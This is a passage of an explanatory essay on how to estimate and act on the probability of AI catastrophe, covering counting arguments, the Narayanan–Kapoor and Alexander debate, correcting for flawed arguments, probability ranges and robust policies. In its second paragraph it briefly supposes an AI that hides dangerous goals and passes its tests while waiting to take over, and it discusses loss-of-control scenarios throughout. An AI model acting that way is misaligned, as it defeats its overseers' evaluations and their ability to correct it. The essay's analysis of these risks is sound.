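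Belrose and Pope stress in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that developers do not pick minds at random. Their counterexample is a network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. Almost every possible rule that fits those examples gives wrong answers to most of the 100 million possible sums. A counting argument would therefore predict that the network would memorise the examples and fail on new sums, but it learned to add. Other researchers did produce networks that fit their training examples and fail on new data, by deliberately rewarding such mistakes, and found them close to the good networks that ordinary training reaches.

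This is strong evidence that counting doesn't work as a general method, but weaker evidence that AI will have safe goals. Researchers can detect memorisation by giving a network new sums, but an AI waiting for a chance to take over would pass its tests. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* goes further and argues that training would have no effect on the goals of any AI capable of planning around it. This assumes the AI becomes that capable before training has shaped its goals.

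The chance of getting a safe AI depends heavily on how it is trained. Suppose that only one in a million possible minds is safe. If training were a million times as likely to produce any particular safe mind as any particular dangerous one, the chance of getting a safe mind would be about even.

| How much training favours safe minds | Chance that the AI is safe |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0001% |
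| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 1 million times | 50% |
| 1 billion times | 99.9% |

Counting possible minds helps estimate the odds only if we know, at least roughly, how strongly training favors some minds over others. One participant in the discussion of counting arguments pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. Nobody knows whether training produces safe goals as easily, and counting minds can't tell us.

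### The case against using such numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement, and none of these is available for human extinction by AI.

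An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers. Choosing a different set of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be good enough for setting prices. Forecasters of AI risk have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

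A tested theory can give a meaningful probability for an event nobody has observed. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

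A good record on ordinary questions can't show whose judgement to trust about rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in 100. Under the squared penalty, the cautious forecaster's average score is worse by 0.01³/3, or about one three-millionth. Luck affects scores much more than that, so it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster is better.

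That figure applies if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would probably be enough. Testing forecasts of rare events separately would take even fewer. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events and none of them happened, the forecasts would almost certainly be too high, because a true 1% chance would produce that result only 0.004% of the time. Researchers can therefore detect a general tendency to exaggerate rare dangers, but they would still have to assume that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events carries over to extinction.

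Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it banned the public release of AI models, for example, it would have to give the people harmed by the ban a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. They don't object to companies or researchers using the forecasts. They also note that people interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist if their estimate were about 1,000 times lower.

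### The defence, and what remains in dispute

Alexander defends probabilities for one-time events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), partly because words are less precise. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Percentages can express the difference without a long list of phrases such as "extraordinarily unlikely".

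He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much a person knows. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone knows to be biased but not in which direction. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and how much evidence supports it is a separate question. He thinks the chance that AI destroys the world is well below 50%, because most technologies don't, but higher than for a harmless technology such as a new way to crack walnuts. Although he defends such numbers, he seems to hold his own loosely. In 2023 he put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, and in 2024 he put the chance of it by 2100 at 20%.

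In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander argues that uncertainty is not reassuring. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that people should therefore go ahead. Alexander replies that if a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, not knowing what the aliens wanted would be no reason to relax. Listing 99 harmless explanations for their visit would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, since the explanations need not be equally likely, just as a die is not equally likely to land on 2 and on something else.

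Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can have probabilities for unique events, and Alexander accepts that people should treat those about AI as less firm than those about elections. The two sides still disagree about whether such forecasts are good enough for governments to use. Alexander points to forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an excellent record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. Alexander has shown that people can express a belief clearly with a number, but he hasn't shown that anyone's number for AI is close to the truth.

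Policymakers who reject the forecasts still have to make a choice, because allowing AI development to continue is also a policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this choice to the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned of the danger. The engineers had no large trials from which to calculate a probability, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim about probability themselves when they say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, even though they consider such claims unreliable on this subject.

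Another reader pointed out that the risk from AI depends on how people respond to it. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth might be close to zero because people would divert it, but they would be foolish to cancel the diversion for that reason. A forecast of AI risk is hard to use unless forecasters specify what precautions they assume people will take. They could give a separate probability for each policy under consideration, which is also what a government needs to know.

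Later writers have mostly extended these positions. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that numerical forecasts make people accountable for their predictions about AI progress and can be used alongside scenario planning. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) apply the complaint about missing evidence to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they say relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They have a stake in the question because critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. Their complaint is fair against claims that doom is nearly certain, but it does not provide evidence that AI is safe.

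### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that includes the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a risk is estimated at one in a million, but the argument behind the estimate has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if the argument were flawed. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the original estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The correction matters much less for moderate estimates, and it lowers very high ones.

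| Risk according to the argument | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9.95% |
| 99% | 30% | 10% | 72% |

A 1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can be in the calculations, the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its actual age, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

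Safety studies of particle colliders have the same weakness. One study used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly risk that a collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the mistake turned out not to matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the risk of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the physicist's reasoning had even a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, that chance would be at least 10³¹ times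 as large as the estimated risk.

The same correction applies to the lowest estimates of AI risk. David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six steps multiply to about one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total is again about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure. In the worked example from the previous section, AI reduced expected deaths only if the chance of takeover was below about 0.03%. The correction moves Thorstad's estimate from far below that limit to above it.

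A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.01%, and the risk in the one-in-a-million example falls from 500 in a million to about 6 in a million. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI, because most arguments about it share assumptions about how training works.

The formula's inputs have to come from outside it. Nobody knows the risk if an argument fails, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues address a different objection, that their method would forbid people even to drop a pencil. They answer that dropping a pencil is no more dangerous than holding it, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world. AI is different because researchers have described several ways it could do enormous harm.

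### Ranges instead of single numbers

A person who can't justify a single probability can use a range. In the worked example, changing one assumption about how much controlled AI would reduce violence moved the chance that AI is less destructive from 33% to 84%. Someone who finds that whole range reasonable could buy a bet that pays $1 if AI is less destructive for under 33 cents, sell one for over 84 cents, and refuse any price in between.

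People who say they have no probability often have a range. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one participant thought nobody should put a number on what a superintelligent AI would want. Another offered an imaginary bet that would pay a billion dollars if AI didn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it did. The first participant conceded that the bets a person accepts imply something about probabilities, and said they were unwilling to bet at around even odds but more willing as the odds became more extreme.

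A range can still guide a decision if every number in it leads to the same choice. In the example, a 1% to 30% chance of takeover made expected deaths with AI 1.5 to 15 times those without it, so AI was worse across the whole range. But if the range also includes Thorstad's estimate, expected deaths with AI at the low end fall slightly below those without it, and the range no longer shows which is worse. Basing the decision on the most frightening estimate would settle the question, but it would also give control of the decision to whoever holds the most extreme view.

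Very wide ranges are also hard to narrow. Suppose someone puts the probability of a claim between one in a million and 999,999 in a million. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true would raise the lower end only to 0.01% and leave the upper end close to 100%. Someone who started with a range this wide could learn a great deal about AI and still be unable to use what they learned.

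### Policies that work under many models

Another approach is to look for a policy with acceptable results under every plausible model, without deciding how likely each model is. A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* recommends this approach, called robust decision-making, for deep uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor favour similar policies, ones that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader added that these policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

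The invented example below shows the harm from three policies, including the harm people would do without AI's help.

| Policy | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control | AI is nearly impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it quickly | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Build it slowly, with checks | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Don't build it | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If people consider only the first two models and accept up to 40 units of harm, building slowly is the only policy that stays within that limit. They don't need to agree on how likely AI is to be hard to control, which helps when their estimates differ a hundredfold.

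Building slowly gives that protection, but it leads to a worse result if AI is easy to control. If the chance that AI is hard to control were only 5%, and the third model were impossible, building quickly would have an expected harm of 14.5 units, compared with 20.5 for building slowly. Building quickly has the lower expected harm whenever that chance is below 12.5%, so someone confident that the risk is low would have good reason to object to the slower policy.

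With the third model added, no policy keeps harm below 40 units in every case. If people raise the limit to 50, the only policy that passes is not building AI at all. The third model describes a future in which AI is nearly impossible to control. People can't decide whether that future is plausible enough to plan for, and so whether to include the model, without some judgement of how probable it is.
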